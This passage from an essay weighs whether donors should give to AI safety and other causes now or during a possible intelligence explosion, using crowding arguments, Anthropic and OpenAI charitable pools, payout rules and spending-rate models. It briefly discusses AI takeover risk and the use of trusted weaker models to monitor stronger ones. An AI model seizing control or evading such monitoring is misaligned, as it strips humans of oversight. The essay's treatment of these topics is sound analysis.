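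The donor has to be faster than the institutions to find bargains like this, and many foundations aren't. Their trustees meet a few times a year, and their staff have spent their careers assessing applications from human organisations. A foundation that did nothing until the explosion began would probably be slow too. It would need to have hired people beforehand with the authority to spend large sums within days.

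Some opportunities also have fixed dates before any intelligence explosion. Money held past an election, for example, can't change its result. Manifund puts spending on the 2026 American elections at $20 billion and expects the 2028 total to be much higher. It argues that having wise leaders in government during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. Whoever wins the presidency in November 2028 will normally serve until January 2033. If the median time to transformative AI is seven years and the hazard is constant, there is about a one in four chance that it arrives during that term.

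Only some donors can use this opportunity, because American law bars private foundations and donor-advised funds from paying for election campaigns. Someone who has already moved a fortune into a foundation can no longer spend it on them. Extra campaign money also quickly becomes less effective in races where both sides already have plenty. But the example shows that the best time to influence a decision can be well before it is made.

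### Who directs the work

Money spent on AI labour can have no influence if the donor can't tell whether the work is good. The case for waiting therefore depends on donors still being able to direct the AI researchers they pay for. In the conversation with Davidson, MacAskill even suggests that a donor could "offload" the running of a foundation to "some aligned AI". Manifund replies that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over.

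This is a serious problem for alignment research, since the donor would have to trust the AI before the research had shown how to make it trustworthy. But AI labour doesn't have to come from the most powerful system. According to Forethought's January note, the most promising ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, already trusted models to monitor stronger ones, protect computer systems and help with alignment research. Donors could pay for a lot of that work without handing over control of anything. The work becomes less useful if capabilities rise so fast that the trusted models soon fall far behind.

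The donor also needs access to advanced AI. MacAskill and Davidson worry about a world in which only a small elite can use superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. Most donors would be outside that elite. An AI company might keep its best system for its own researchers and sell last year's model to everyone else. A philanthropist with $10 billion would then be trying to influence events with worse advice than the people making the decisions.

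Other kinds of work are easier to check. An expert can read a philosophical argument about population ethics, and engineers can test whether a new air filter removes viruses. The case for saving is stronger for a donor who wants to pay for air filters than for one who wants to solve alignment, because nobody has to trust the AI that designed the filters.

### What survival is worth

The risk of an AI takeover looks like an obvious reason to spend now, because saved money is worthless afterwards. How strong a reason it is depends on what the donor would buy today. Forethought separates two ways of improving the long-term future:

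**takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover**

**trajectory impact = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding takeover**

If a donor is choosing between safety research now and a fund for improving the world after AGI, the risk of an AI takeover strongly favours spending now, because the research aims to prevent a takeover and the fund would be useless after one. If the donor is instead choosing between two ways of improving a future that people survive to see, such as a campaign against AI-assisted coups now or a larger one later, a takeover would ruin both. The risk then lowers the value of both options by the same proportion and doesn't affect which is better, unless one of them also makes a takeover less likely.

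So the objection that a takeover may come first mainly applies to donors whose best option today is to prevent one. Denkenberger complains that MacAskill hardly mentions risk in the conversation. That would be strange if MacAskill thought survival was the main goal, but it makes more sense given how he thinks about futures in which humanity survives.

In the January note, he and Taylor estimate how likely humanity is to reach a near-best future if AI doesn't take over. They assume that such futures contain nearly all the value at stake, and multiply four probabilities, each conditional on the ones above it:

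| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | MacAskill, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80.1% | 80% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 98.5% | 96% | 97% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% | 16% | 65% | 19.5% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation | 50% | 34.5% | 55% | 41.6% |
| All four | 21% | 4.4% | 27% | 6.8% |

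The years are when AI research becomes fully automated. Both set a fifth probability to 1 for simplicity, so the totals are probably too high. They say some of the inputs are guesses they can't fully explain, and that repeating the exercise on another day could easily change which year comes out best. Still, 21% is much higher than 4.4%, and nearly all of the difference comes from the bottom two probabilities. MacAskill thinks very few sets of human values would lead to a near-best future, even after much reflection.

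Suppose the risk of takeover is 20%. On MacAskill's 2027 figures, the expected value of the future if humanity survives is 4.4% of the best possible. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point then adds 0.01 × 0.044 = 0.00044 to the overall expected value. Raising the 4.4% to 5.4% adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, about 18 times as much. On Taylor's figures, a one-point increase in the value of surviving adds about four times as much as a one-point reduction in risk. For someone who thinks surviving gets humanity 90% of the way to the best future, the two improvements are worth about the same.

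A percentage point of progress towards giving power to people with better values may be much harder to buy than a percentage point of progress towards survival. Safety researchers can describe what a successful method would do, but nobody has shown how $1 million could give power to people with better values. Carol N suggests that this is partly why someone with MacAskill's view would wait, because the intelligence explosion may make it clearer how to influence what comes after it. This is nearsightedness again, and it is unusually severe for this goal. A donor who mainly wants people to survive has much less reason to wait, because that goal is already clear enough.

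### Spending 5% or 50%

A donor who had $10 billion in August 2026 would have to spend about $150 million a year to give away MacAskill's 5% by the end of 2029, or $0.9–1.5 billion a year to give away Manifund's 30–50%.

The formulas from earlier sections can show what each figure assumes about influence. Suppose the donor spends a share x before the explosion, and the rest grows G-fold and goes out during it. Let M be how many times as much good the last dollar would do during the explosion as before it if the donor spent the same amount in both periods, allowing for the chance that nobody could use the money later. The best plan makes the last dollar equally valuable in both periods, which requires:

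**M = ((1 − x)G / x)^η / G**

With tenfold growth, the shares imply these values of M:

| η | 5% before the explosion | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 19 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 262 | 11 | 3.2 |

When η is 1, the growth rate cancels out. A donor who spends 5% early must then think money will matter 19 times as much during the explosion as before it, while one who spends half early must think it will matter equally in both periods. When η is 1.5, the donor who spends 5% early must think money will matter 262 times as much during the explosion, which is hard to believe given the chance that the money becomes useless. When η is 0.5, the same donor need only think it will matter 1.4 times as much.

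So tenfold returns alone can't justify the 5% figure. The donor also has to be able to spend the larger fund without the grants getting much worse, which AI labour is supposed to make possible. If hiring AI removes the bottleneck, 5% is reasonable even for someone who thinks the explosion is only slightly more influential than the present. If organisations still need years to grow, Manifund's range is much easier to defend. The calculation treats both periods alike and leaves out other donors, whose growing wealth is Manifund's first objection.

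Some of the gap may come from the donor's size. According to Manifund, MacAskill thinks the good opportunities available now are "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". A donor who put $300 million a year into them would use about $1 billion by the end of 2029, which is 5% of a $20 billion fortune but 50% of a $2 billion one. MacAskill accepts that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who couldn't use up those opportunities. Manifund thinks large donors can find opportunities worth far more than a few hundred million dollars a year. Its quick examples are giving $100 million to its own regranting programme and buying Hampshire College. The first would benefit Manifund and the second is at least half joking, so neither is strong evidence that another few billion dollars would be well spent.

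A donor also has to consider that the explosion may not come when expected. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, asks how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers are to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported that Anthropic's model Claude estimated the chance at 10%, but the respondent would have guessed higher. If a donor had spent 5% of a fund and kept the rest in AI shares, such a crash would leave 19% of the original fund, compared with 12% if the donor had already spent 40%. The responses also suggest that funding would be worth much less after such a crash. Cotton-Barratt's model supports this, since a later explosion gives other people more time to work on the problem.

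## Other donors' money and the limits on spending it

The last dollar a charity receives in a year does the same amount of good whoever gives it, so a donor choosing when to give has to forecast what other people will give. If everyone else holds their money until 2030, good projects will be short of money in 2027, and a donor can do a lot of good by funding them then. The donor should save some money for later years if everyone else gives in 2027, because funding will be scarce afterwards.

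In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman considers a donor with $200,000 to give to a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. Splitting the gift evenly between the two years, instead of giving it all now, moves $100,000 from a year in which it would raise the charity's funding by 9% to one in which it would raise it by 1%. If each 1% increase does the same amount of good, the $100,000 would have to grow to about $909,000 within a year to justify the delay. Kaufman usually gives away 50% each year but was considering drawing on savings to give more, and regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

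### How much money is coming

Kaufman was expecting new money from Anthropic's staff, whose shares now trade publicly. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. By 23 November the price was $87.64. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three pools of charitable money that depend on the share price.

Anthropic has contributed 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion, to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% from a set baseline. Anthropic hasn't announced when the fund will start giving. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company has said the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political campaigns.

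Employees hold the next pool of money. About half of them have joined a charity matching scheme, in which the company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge and one for each that newer staff pledge. TechCrunch estimated that the pledges and match were worth $76 billion when the shares traded at $95, which is about $70 billion at the later price. A lock-up of up to 180 days after the listing prevents most employees from selling or giving away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

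Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. In its filing, Anthropic describes such pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, but they may be able to sell some shares after about 180 days.

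The largest pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that a tax filing valued its stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, roughly one four-thousandth of the stake's value. Its giving has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it approved $1 billion in grants in the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million.

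| Pool | Value | Kind of figure | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | Tax filing, end of 2025 | Already giving |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $118 billion | Press estimate, not binding | From about May 2027, fully by November 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Shares in company filing at market price | No date announced |
| Anthropic employees and match | $70 billion | Press estimate | Mostly from spring 2027 |

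With all the Anthropic figures at the 23 November price, these add up to about $430 billion. In May, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, put the total for the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees lower, at $370 billion. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) assumed that the owners would want to give away 10% a year, or $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and the owners aimed for 15%, they would intend to give roughly $100 billion a year. Ransohoff calls this napkin math and describes the result as intended spending, which could be much more than people actually give. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving uses a similar figure of $40 billion, but The Next Web traces it to Ransohoff, so it isn't a second estimate.

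The assumed giving rate matters more than the share price. In the conversation Asterisk recorded, Rob Reich pointed out that rich donors in earlier waves of philanthropy gave away only about 1–1.5% a year. At that rate, $430 billion would produce $4–6 billion in donations a year instead of $43 billion.

Only part of the money will go to any one cause. Philanthropists will give AI safety nonprofits an estimated $1.6 billion in 2026, about three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving, and the total has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. Informal estimates of the money that might eventually be available for AI safety range from $40 billion to $100 billion. Spending 10% of that a year on top of today's giving would raise the field's yearly funding to between $5.6 billion and $11.6 billion, about 3.5 to 7 times the present level.

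### When everyone's shares rise together

Manifund bases its first objection to MacAskill on crowding, the fall in the marginal value of a dollar when other donors fund the same work. Suppose a donor can give $1 billion now and provide half of a field's $2 billion. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other AI shareholders plan to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. The donor's $10 billion will then be 1% of the field's annual funding. If impact is proportional to share of funding, waiting will have cut the donor's impact by a factor of 50.

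The tenfold return doesn't affect that result, because the other donors own the same kind of stock. The donor's share of total funding falls only because so many new people start giving. If a small donor's impact depends on their share of funding, holding makes sense only if their money will grow faster than the field's total funding. AI safety giving is growing 1.6-fold a year, so the donor would need a return of more than 60% a year, even before the money from Anthropic's listing arrives.

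Manifund overstates the problem by comparing a $2 billion field, about the size of AI safety philanthropy today, with $100 billion a year, the top of Ransohoff's range for every cause that AI donors might support. A trillion dollars a year would be well above the $617 billion that Americans gave to all charities in 2025. If the estimates for AI safety alone are right, new donors would reduce a small donor's share to between a third and a seventh of what it is now. That is still a strong reason to give early, but a much weaker one than a 50-fold fall would be.

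The assumption that a donor's impact depends only on their share of total donations also needs checking. If it were true, doubling everybody's donations would achieve nothing, since nobody's share would change. That is roughly what happens in an election campaign when both sides raise more money, but a bed net protects a child however many nets other people have bought.

The η from the earlier formulas covers both cases if it measures how quickly the last grant gets worse as the whole field spends more. The table below gives the good done by waiting and giving $10 billion, divided by the good done by giving $1 billion now. It includes Manifund's trillion-dollar field and one a tenth that size, and assumes the available projects don't otherwise change.

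| η | $1 trillion a year | $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |

When η is 1, the results are close to those of the share rule, under which waiting would do 0.02 or 0.2 times as much good as spending now. One informal estimate for AI safety is that doubling the field's spending would halve the value of the last dollar, which is what an η of 1 means. On that estimate, Manifund is right about AI safety even if the field grows much less than Manifund expects. For cash transfers to poor families, η should be close to zero until donors have reached most of the world's poorest people, so other donors' money gives little reason to hurry. η could also be low for buying AI labour, if enough of it is for sale.

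Crowding also depends on what the new donors want to fund. People who made their money at AI companies will probably fund plenty of technical safety research, but few of them may want to pay for campaigns to pause AI development. A donor who favours a pause can therefore expect fewer others to fund the same work later, so crowding gives them less reason to give early.

### The case for selling AI shares now

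In 2025 a group of AI safety advocates urged people with shares in leading AI companies to sell and donate most of what they planned to give eventually, even if the shares kept beating the market. AI safety donors already owned tens of billions of dollars, mostly in shares they couldn't easily sell, and were spending only a few per cent of it a year. Donors fund the best grants first each year, so additional money in the same year does less good. The advocates therefore argued that donors as a group should spread their spending more evenly across years, which meant giving more before the shares became easy to sell.

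They also argued that early grants let organisations absorb more money later. MacAskill supports this kind of preparatory spending, but they applied it especially to politics, where small laws often prepare the way for bigger ones. Someone who arrives with $100 million in the year of the decisive vote can't buy the precedents that earlier laws set. For example, the American Civil Rights Act of 1957 was limited, but it set precedents for the much stronger laws of 1964 and 1965.

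Their most distinctive argument was that opponents get richer too. At the time, AI safety advocates were spending roughly $10 million a year on American policy, while figures in the AI industry had announced plans to spend more than $100 million against regulation. Suppose the advocates spend $10 million and their opponents spend $100 million in the same year. An extra $20 million would raise the advocates' share of total spending from 9% to 23%. If everyone waited and all the money grew tenfold, an extra $200 million would raise it by the same amount, so the advocates would gain no influence from their investment returns. The share rule fits well here because each side spends much of its money cancelling out the other's.

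The fit is imperfect because not all AI money is on the same side. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The advocates also expected money to matter less once voters start choosing candidates by their AI policies, because politicians will then have to follow public opinion. That is another reason to spend before AI becomes a major election issue.

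Anyone who ignored them did very well over the following year. When Kaufman wrote in December 2025, Anthropic was reportedly considering a listing at $300 billion. Allowing for some dilution, shares held from that valuation to the listing at $1.5 trillion ended up worth almost five times as much. AI safety giving grew only 1.6-fold over about the same period, from roughly $1 billion a year, so the shares grew much faster than the crowding from other donors.

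But most of those gains can't be spent yet, and when the lock-ups end, a great deal of money will become available at about the same time. Under the share rule, waiting while $1 grows to $5 is better than selling in 2025 only if AI safety funding is below about $5 billion a year when the shareholder gives. The estimates above range from $5.6 billion to $11.6 billion, so selling in 2025 is slightly better at the low end and clearly better at the high end. If new donors take several years to start giving, waiting may still be better, provided the shareholder gives before they do.

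Employees under a lock-up can't follow the advice now, but donors with cash can, and Berger says they should probably try to spend faster. Cheap and effective projects that lack money today may all have funders in two years. Coefficient Giving acted on this in July 2026 by raising its commitment to GiveWell, which finds and funds effective global health charities, to $1 billion.

### Whether skill or cash is in short supply

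Critics of the 2025 argument replied that a lack of cash had not limited spending. One critic thought Open Philanthropy could have spent ten times as much on AI safety without running out of readily available money. If it chose not to, something else must have been holding it back, such as caution or a shortage of people who can tell good projects from bad ones. In that case, another shareholder's donation in 2025 would have done less good than the advocates thought.

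Large-scale giving seems to need many skilled people. Coefficient Giving took more than a decade to reach about $1 billion a year in giving, and Reich puts its staff at 180. At the same ratio, giving away Ransohoff's $37 billion a year would take about 6,700 people. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Reich says wealthy donors in Silicon Valley want to be effective, give everything away in their lifetimes and employ few people, but can usually manage only two of the three.

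Ransohoff illustrates the gap by noting that $50 billion a year would pay for six Gates Foundations, 100 GiveWells, or 5,000 think tanks like the Institute for Progress. One reader objected that this counts only organisations that technology donors already admire. The United States has about 1.5 million charities, most of them very small, and $50 billion would give 200,000 of them $250,000 each. That would spend the money, but the 200,000th grant might do much less good than the first.

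The evidence of room for more funding is better in global health and poverty. Berger compares the expected $40 billion a year with the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid, which were about the same size. Restoring what those cuts ended may not be the best use of the money, but it sets a minimum for what donors could achieve. The Center for Global Development argues that donors can spend $50 billion a year effectively. Spending more still requires preparation. GiveDirectly makes its payments by mobile phone, and many poor households don't have one, so it has spent part of 2026 building up a supply of phones that cost about $15 each. A million new recipients without phones would need about $15 million in phones before receiving any cash.

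The critics' reply is strong for AI safety research and weak for cash transfers. It also supports waiting less than it first seems to. If skill is scarce now, it will be even scarcer relative to money after the lock-ups end, unless somebody pays to develop it. Suppose $2 million spent now adds ten grantmakers by 2028, each directing $5.5 million a year, about the average at Coefficient Giving. If their judgement makes those grants 10% more effective, the improvement is worth $5.5 million a year. The donor would already need some skill to do this, and a badly chosen grantmaker would make the grants worse.

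Spending quickly without that skill can also damage a field. MacAskill and Davidson discuss crowding by new donors as a consideration against their own view, and Forethought's summary also lists the danger that too much spending attracts grifters. This danger would also apply to their plan, which concentrates far more spending into a shorter period. It is easier to control in established areas such as malaria prevention, where evaluators know what results to look for, than in AI safety, where even experts disagree about which research is useful.

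Charities face a different risk if they prepare for money that never comes. A group that doubles its staff in early 2027 because of the founders' pledges might have to lay off the new employees if the shares crash or the founders change their minds. Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research into the welfare of wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too much on one funder. They learned this partly from the case of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor who went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. Cash donated now lets a charity grow without relying on a pledge.

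### Payout rules and donor-advised funds

A private foundation that started in the middle of 2026 and gave only the legally required 5% a year would have paid out about 16% by the end of 2029, even if its investments didn't grow. That is about three times the 5% MacAskill suggested for the whole period, so a donor who has already put a fortune into a private foundation can't easily follow his advice.

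The OpenAI Foundation doesn't face this requirement because it is legally a public charity. Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation. It would then have to pay out 5% of its assets a year, which is more than $8 billion based on its end-of-2025 assets, compared with the $1 billion it approved in eight months. It may be slow to sell its OpenAI shares because it also controls the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy contrasts it with the foundations that California created in the 1990s when nonprofit health insurers became businesses. Those foundations had separate leadership from the companies that produced their wealth.

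Donor-advised funds have no payout requirement, so a donor can put in shares before a company goes public and wait 12 years to decide where the money goes, or never decide. According to Fortune (2026), these accounts hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year. Reich calls them "a scandal". The firms that manage them earn fees on whatever stays invested, so they gain when donors delay. Reich says wealth advisers are marketing the funds to newly rich Anthropic employees.

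Berger is much less worried. He thinks the funds pay out about 20% a year, four times the minimum for private foundations, and that other parts of the tax system favour the rich more. For example, donors pay no capital gains tax on donated shares that have risen in value, and people with higher incomes get a larger subsidy for each dollar they give. Reich agrees that donor-advised funds aren't the worst problem in charity law, but replies that the 20% is an overall figure and individual accounts vary greatly. Some donors empty theirs within a few years, while others leave the money there for life.

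The figures support Reich on this point. Bridgespan (2024) cites a median payout rate of only 9%. The overall rate can be much higher than the median because a few accounts pay out nearly everything. If nine accounts of equal size each pay out 9% and a tenth pays out all its money, the overall rate is about 18%. A young engineer who opens an account, gets busy at work and never decides where to give will probably pay out a small share, as the nine do.

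For someone with a seven-year median timeline, that difference is large. Ignoring investment growth, an account that pays out 20% of its balance each year will have given away 79% of the original money after seven years, compared with 48% at a 9% payout rate and 30% at 5%. Reich suggests that anyone who uses a donor-advised fund should commit to paying out 10 or 20% a year. MacAskill might reasonably advise a slower schedule for a donor who can spend well during an intelligence explosion, but the donor would still have to choose that schedule, because the account won't force them to give when the time comes.

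## Models that calculate a yearly spending rate

The constant-hazard formula gave a spending rate of 7.7–10.4% a year for a seven-year median, but it assumes that each grant does good independently of the others. The value of AI safety work depends instead on how much of it exists when AI arrives. Three models published between 2021 and 2026 take other approaches, and give starting rates of 5% to 35% a year for donors who expect AI in seven to ten years.

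### One fund for all AI safety

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, imagined that all AI safety donors act as one. Once a decade, for two centuries, they decide what share of their money to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. When AGI arrives, everyone dies if the donors have paid for too little research. If they have paid for enough, everyone survives and the donors spend what is left on whatever good things then exist. Nobody knows the date or the amount of research required, so Dickens gave each a log-normal distribution. The donors try to maximise the sum, over all the decades, of:

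**chance AGI arrives in that decade × chance the research is enough × logarithm of the money left**

The model's six inputs are the starting money, the investment return, and a median and a spread for each of the two distributions. Each decade, the fund is multiplied by (1 − share spent) × (1 + return)^10. At a 5% yearly return, a fund that spends 30% in a decade still grows by 14%.

Dickens took a median AGI date of 2050 from a review of expert surveys. With that date, the best plan spends nothing while AGI is very unlikely. Spending rises to a peak of about 30% a decade, or 3% a year, once the median is within a few decades, and falls after the median has passed. With a median 100 years away, the donors spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. With a median ten years away, they spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year after that if AGI still hasn't come.

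These rates are low mainly because the donors want money left over. In an earlier draft, Dickens had them minimise only the chance of extinction. They then spent much more each decade, and in some cases spent everything at once, usually in or just before the decade of greatest risk. Dickens dropped that version because donors who can buy only one thing will obviously buy a lot of it. William Kiely objected in a comment that if friendly AGI secures an astronomically valuable future, a little more money at the end hardly matters, so altruists should maximise the chance of getting there. Dickens replied that the new version wasn't necessarily more accurate, but that it was a harder test of whether timelines matter at all, and they still did. If Kiely is right, the best spending rate may be higher than 5%.

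The logarithm also makes the answer depend on the unit of money, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, the same value the model gives to extinction. Suppose the donors have $1 billion and a 50% chance of survival, and are considering spending 30% of the fund. If the fund is measured in millions of dollars, the spending is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival to at least 52.7%, but 50.9% is enough if the fund is measured in single dollars.

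Dickens also assumed that donors can turn money into research instantly and at any scale, which makes waiting look safer than it is. When a reader asked what would happen if people were scarcer than money, Dickens modelled a movement that has 1% of the labour it needs and can increase it by 20% a year through recruitment and training. With a median AGI date of 2050, everyone works on growth until 2050, and about 30% of each decade's labour goes to research after that. This plan takes Ord's advice about early growth to an extreme, and it fails completely if AGI arrives before 2050.

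### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also imagined a single funder, but one who cares only about the chance that AGI goes well and has no use for leftover money. The funder has three stocks. Money (M) earns a return until the funder spends it. Research (R) covers safety knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence (I) is control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or through laws. With x for yearly spending on research, y for yearly spending on influence, and their best guesses filled in, the stocks change each year by:

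**change in M = rM − x − y**

**change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R**

**change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I**

The return r starts at 20%, roughly the rate at which effective altruism's money had been growing, and falls towards 8.5% over about ten years. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 mean that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research or 15% more new influence. Research goes out of date slowly, at 3% a year. Influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, because a company whose managers listen to safety researchers may lose its lead to one whose managers don't. Influence also gets more expensive as other people compete for it. The factor c was 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, and it eventually falls to 0.02, when the same influence costs 50 times as much as in 2015.

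Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, which determines the chance of success, Q:

**S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)**

**Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))**

In the first formula, research and influence can partly substitute for each other, but a funder with a lot of one and none of the other does badly. The second is an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation achieves little when the funder is very unprepared, a great deal in the middle, and little again when success is almost certain. S₀ is the amount of preparation that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the middle of the curve is. The funder then maximises the average of Q over all possible arrival dates, weighted by the probability of each date and discounted at 2% a year to account for the risk of other catastrophes.

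Finding the best schedule is a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering something that changes over time. The method gives each stock a "shadow price" at every date, which is how much one more unit would add to the overall chance of success. On the best path, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar kept in the fund are all worth the same. If research doubles in value relative to money, the funder should spend about 2.7 times as much on it. The best path is hard to compute because the starting stocks are known but the shadow prices are known only at the end, when anything left over is worthless. A computer has to search for a path that fits both ends, and it sometimes finds one that is better than similar paths but not the best overall.

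The table gives average yearly spending between 2022 and 2030 as a share of the fund. The figures in brackets are the gain in the chance of success, after discounting, compared with spending a constant 4% a year.

| Difficulty of success | 2030 median | 2040 median | 2050 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
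| Hard | 35% (+12.3%) | 8% (+5.9%) | 5–6.5% (+1.6%) |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their money a year, and in some cases up to 35%, when they were actually spending at most 3%. The best schedule usually gave a 5–15% higher chance of success than spending only the fund's investment income. These gains are relative, so a 15% gain would raise a 30% chance of success to 34.5%. The gain over the community's projected spending was 15–50% in one published version and 5–35% in another. In one set of results, 10% more money raised the chance of success by about 5%, and 50% more money raised it by 22%. The 5–15% gain from the best schedule was therefore worth about as much as 10–35% more funding.

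A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, but slower spending if the median forecast is 2040 or 2050, because the funder then has time to save until the fund is large enough to reach the steep part of the curve. For the same reason, a funder who starts with ten times as much money should spend a larger share of it each year. Saving for a late arrival despite expecting an early one is best only in unusual cases. In one example, success would have a 0.1% chance if AGI came that year, but the odds could improve quickly over a few decades of preparation.

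### How far to trust the 2022 rates

Nearly all of the model's roughly 40 inputs are guesses. Cook, who supplied them, reported spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". A month after publication, Cook reran the model with random values for almost every input and looked for a spending schedule that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are much lower than most in the table. However, the simulations used few samples and let funders spend some of their savings in a final period when they knew AGI was coming, which Cook thought probably lowered the result.

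Cook and Corlouer call that final period a "fire alarm". With their guesses, spending 10% of the fund over six months of warning raised the chance of success by 36%. But a reader who checked the equations found that the value of this late spending depends on the unit of money, much as the logarithm does in Dickens's model. The exponent on research spending drops from 0.3 to 0.05 when the fire alarm begins. If a $4 billion fund spends 10% on research in six months, the spending appears to produce 19% as much research as it would have before the alarm when money is measured in millions of dollars, but only 0.6% when it is measured in single dollars. The reader thought such mistakes made the model's numbers unreliable. This error doesn't affect the table, which assumes no fire alarm, or the random simulations, which kept the exponents the same throughout.

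The model's assumption of a single funder is a bigger one. If a donor controls only part of the money, other donors may respond to early grants by giving less, so the donor's best spending rate depends on what the others do. Cook thought the assumption was reasonable for AI safety, where funders shared a goal. It was more reasonable in 2022, when a few people controlled most of the money, than it is now that thousands of AI company employees are about to become donors. The model also leaves out research that anyone else pays for, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness. It also assumes that no grant does harm, but one reader suspected that spending several times faster would have given effective altruism a reputation for waste.

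Some of the model's inputs soon went out of date. Its starting fund of $4 billion came from an estimate that effective altruists had $32.3 billion, including Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, which disappeared the following month. Money from AI companies has since made that estimate far too low. Ransohoff thinks these companies' shareholders might want to give $37 billion a year across all causes, about nine times the model's whole fund.

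Timelines have also shortened. The 2040 column matched the Metaculus median in October 2022. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company that had one would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This milestone comes before AGI, but someone with that forecast is unlikely to have an AGI median of 2040. The 2030 column used a median about eight years away in 2022, so it is now the closest match for a donor whose median is seven years away. More money and shorter timelines both raise the best rate in this model, so its middle estimate of 12% a year is probably too low if the rest of the model is right.

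### A peak after the most likely year

A second model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* replaces money with capacity, which includes skills, trust and knowledge as well as funds. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. The funder can "crunch", Cook and Corlouer's term for using up some capacity on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value, such as asking politicians for favours or adding safety features to current AI systems. After two years, only 37% of that work is still useful.

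In the model, the funder should crunch hardest after the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive. One reader found this counterintuitive and asked whether it was a reason to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer explained that waiting is better as long as capacity grows faster than the yearly probability of AGI falls. Suppose AGI has a 6% chance of arriving in the most likely year and a 5.4% chance of arriving in the next. If capacity grows by 20% between the two years, effort saved for the second year is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as much in expectation.

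The most likely year for AGI can also be much earlier than the median, because the long tail of a log-normal timeline moves the median later without moving the peak. In the middle column, with a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2060, the most likely year is about 2027. A funder who waited until after 2027 to use up most of their capacity would hardly be late.

So the result isn't absurd, but it depends on rapid growth continuing. If capacity grew by only 5% a year, waiting from the first year to the second would give 0.9 × 1.05 ≈ 0.95, and the funder should crunch earlier. The objection is also stronger for a donor who puts most of their probability on AGI arriving around one date, since the chance of AGI then falls quickly once that date has passed. Even with a median AGI date of 2030, the model's best crunching rate was only 5–10% of capacity a year. The log-normal curve starts at zero,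 so it gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years, and Cook and Corlouer accepted that a higher chance in those years would mean starting faster.

### Spreading a fund over possible dates

The rule Dickens published in May 2026 is much simpler. It was for one person's donor-advised fund, and it doesn't model safety research. Dickens assumes that money has no value after the "singularity", meaning the arrival of transformative AI. If the date were known, Dickens would give the same amount every year until then, because early gifts have more time to compound and later ones benefit from better information. Someone who can't tell which matters more may as well spread the money evenly.

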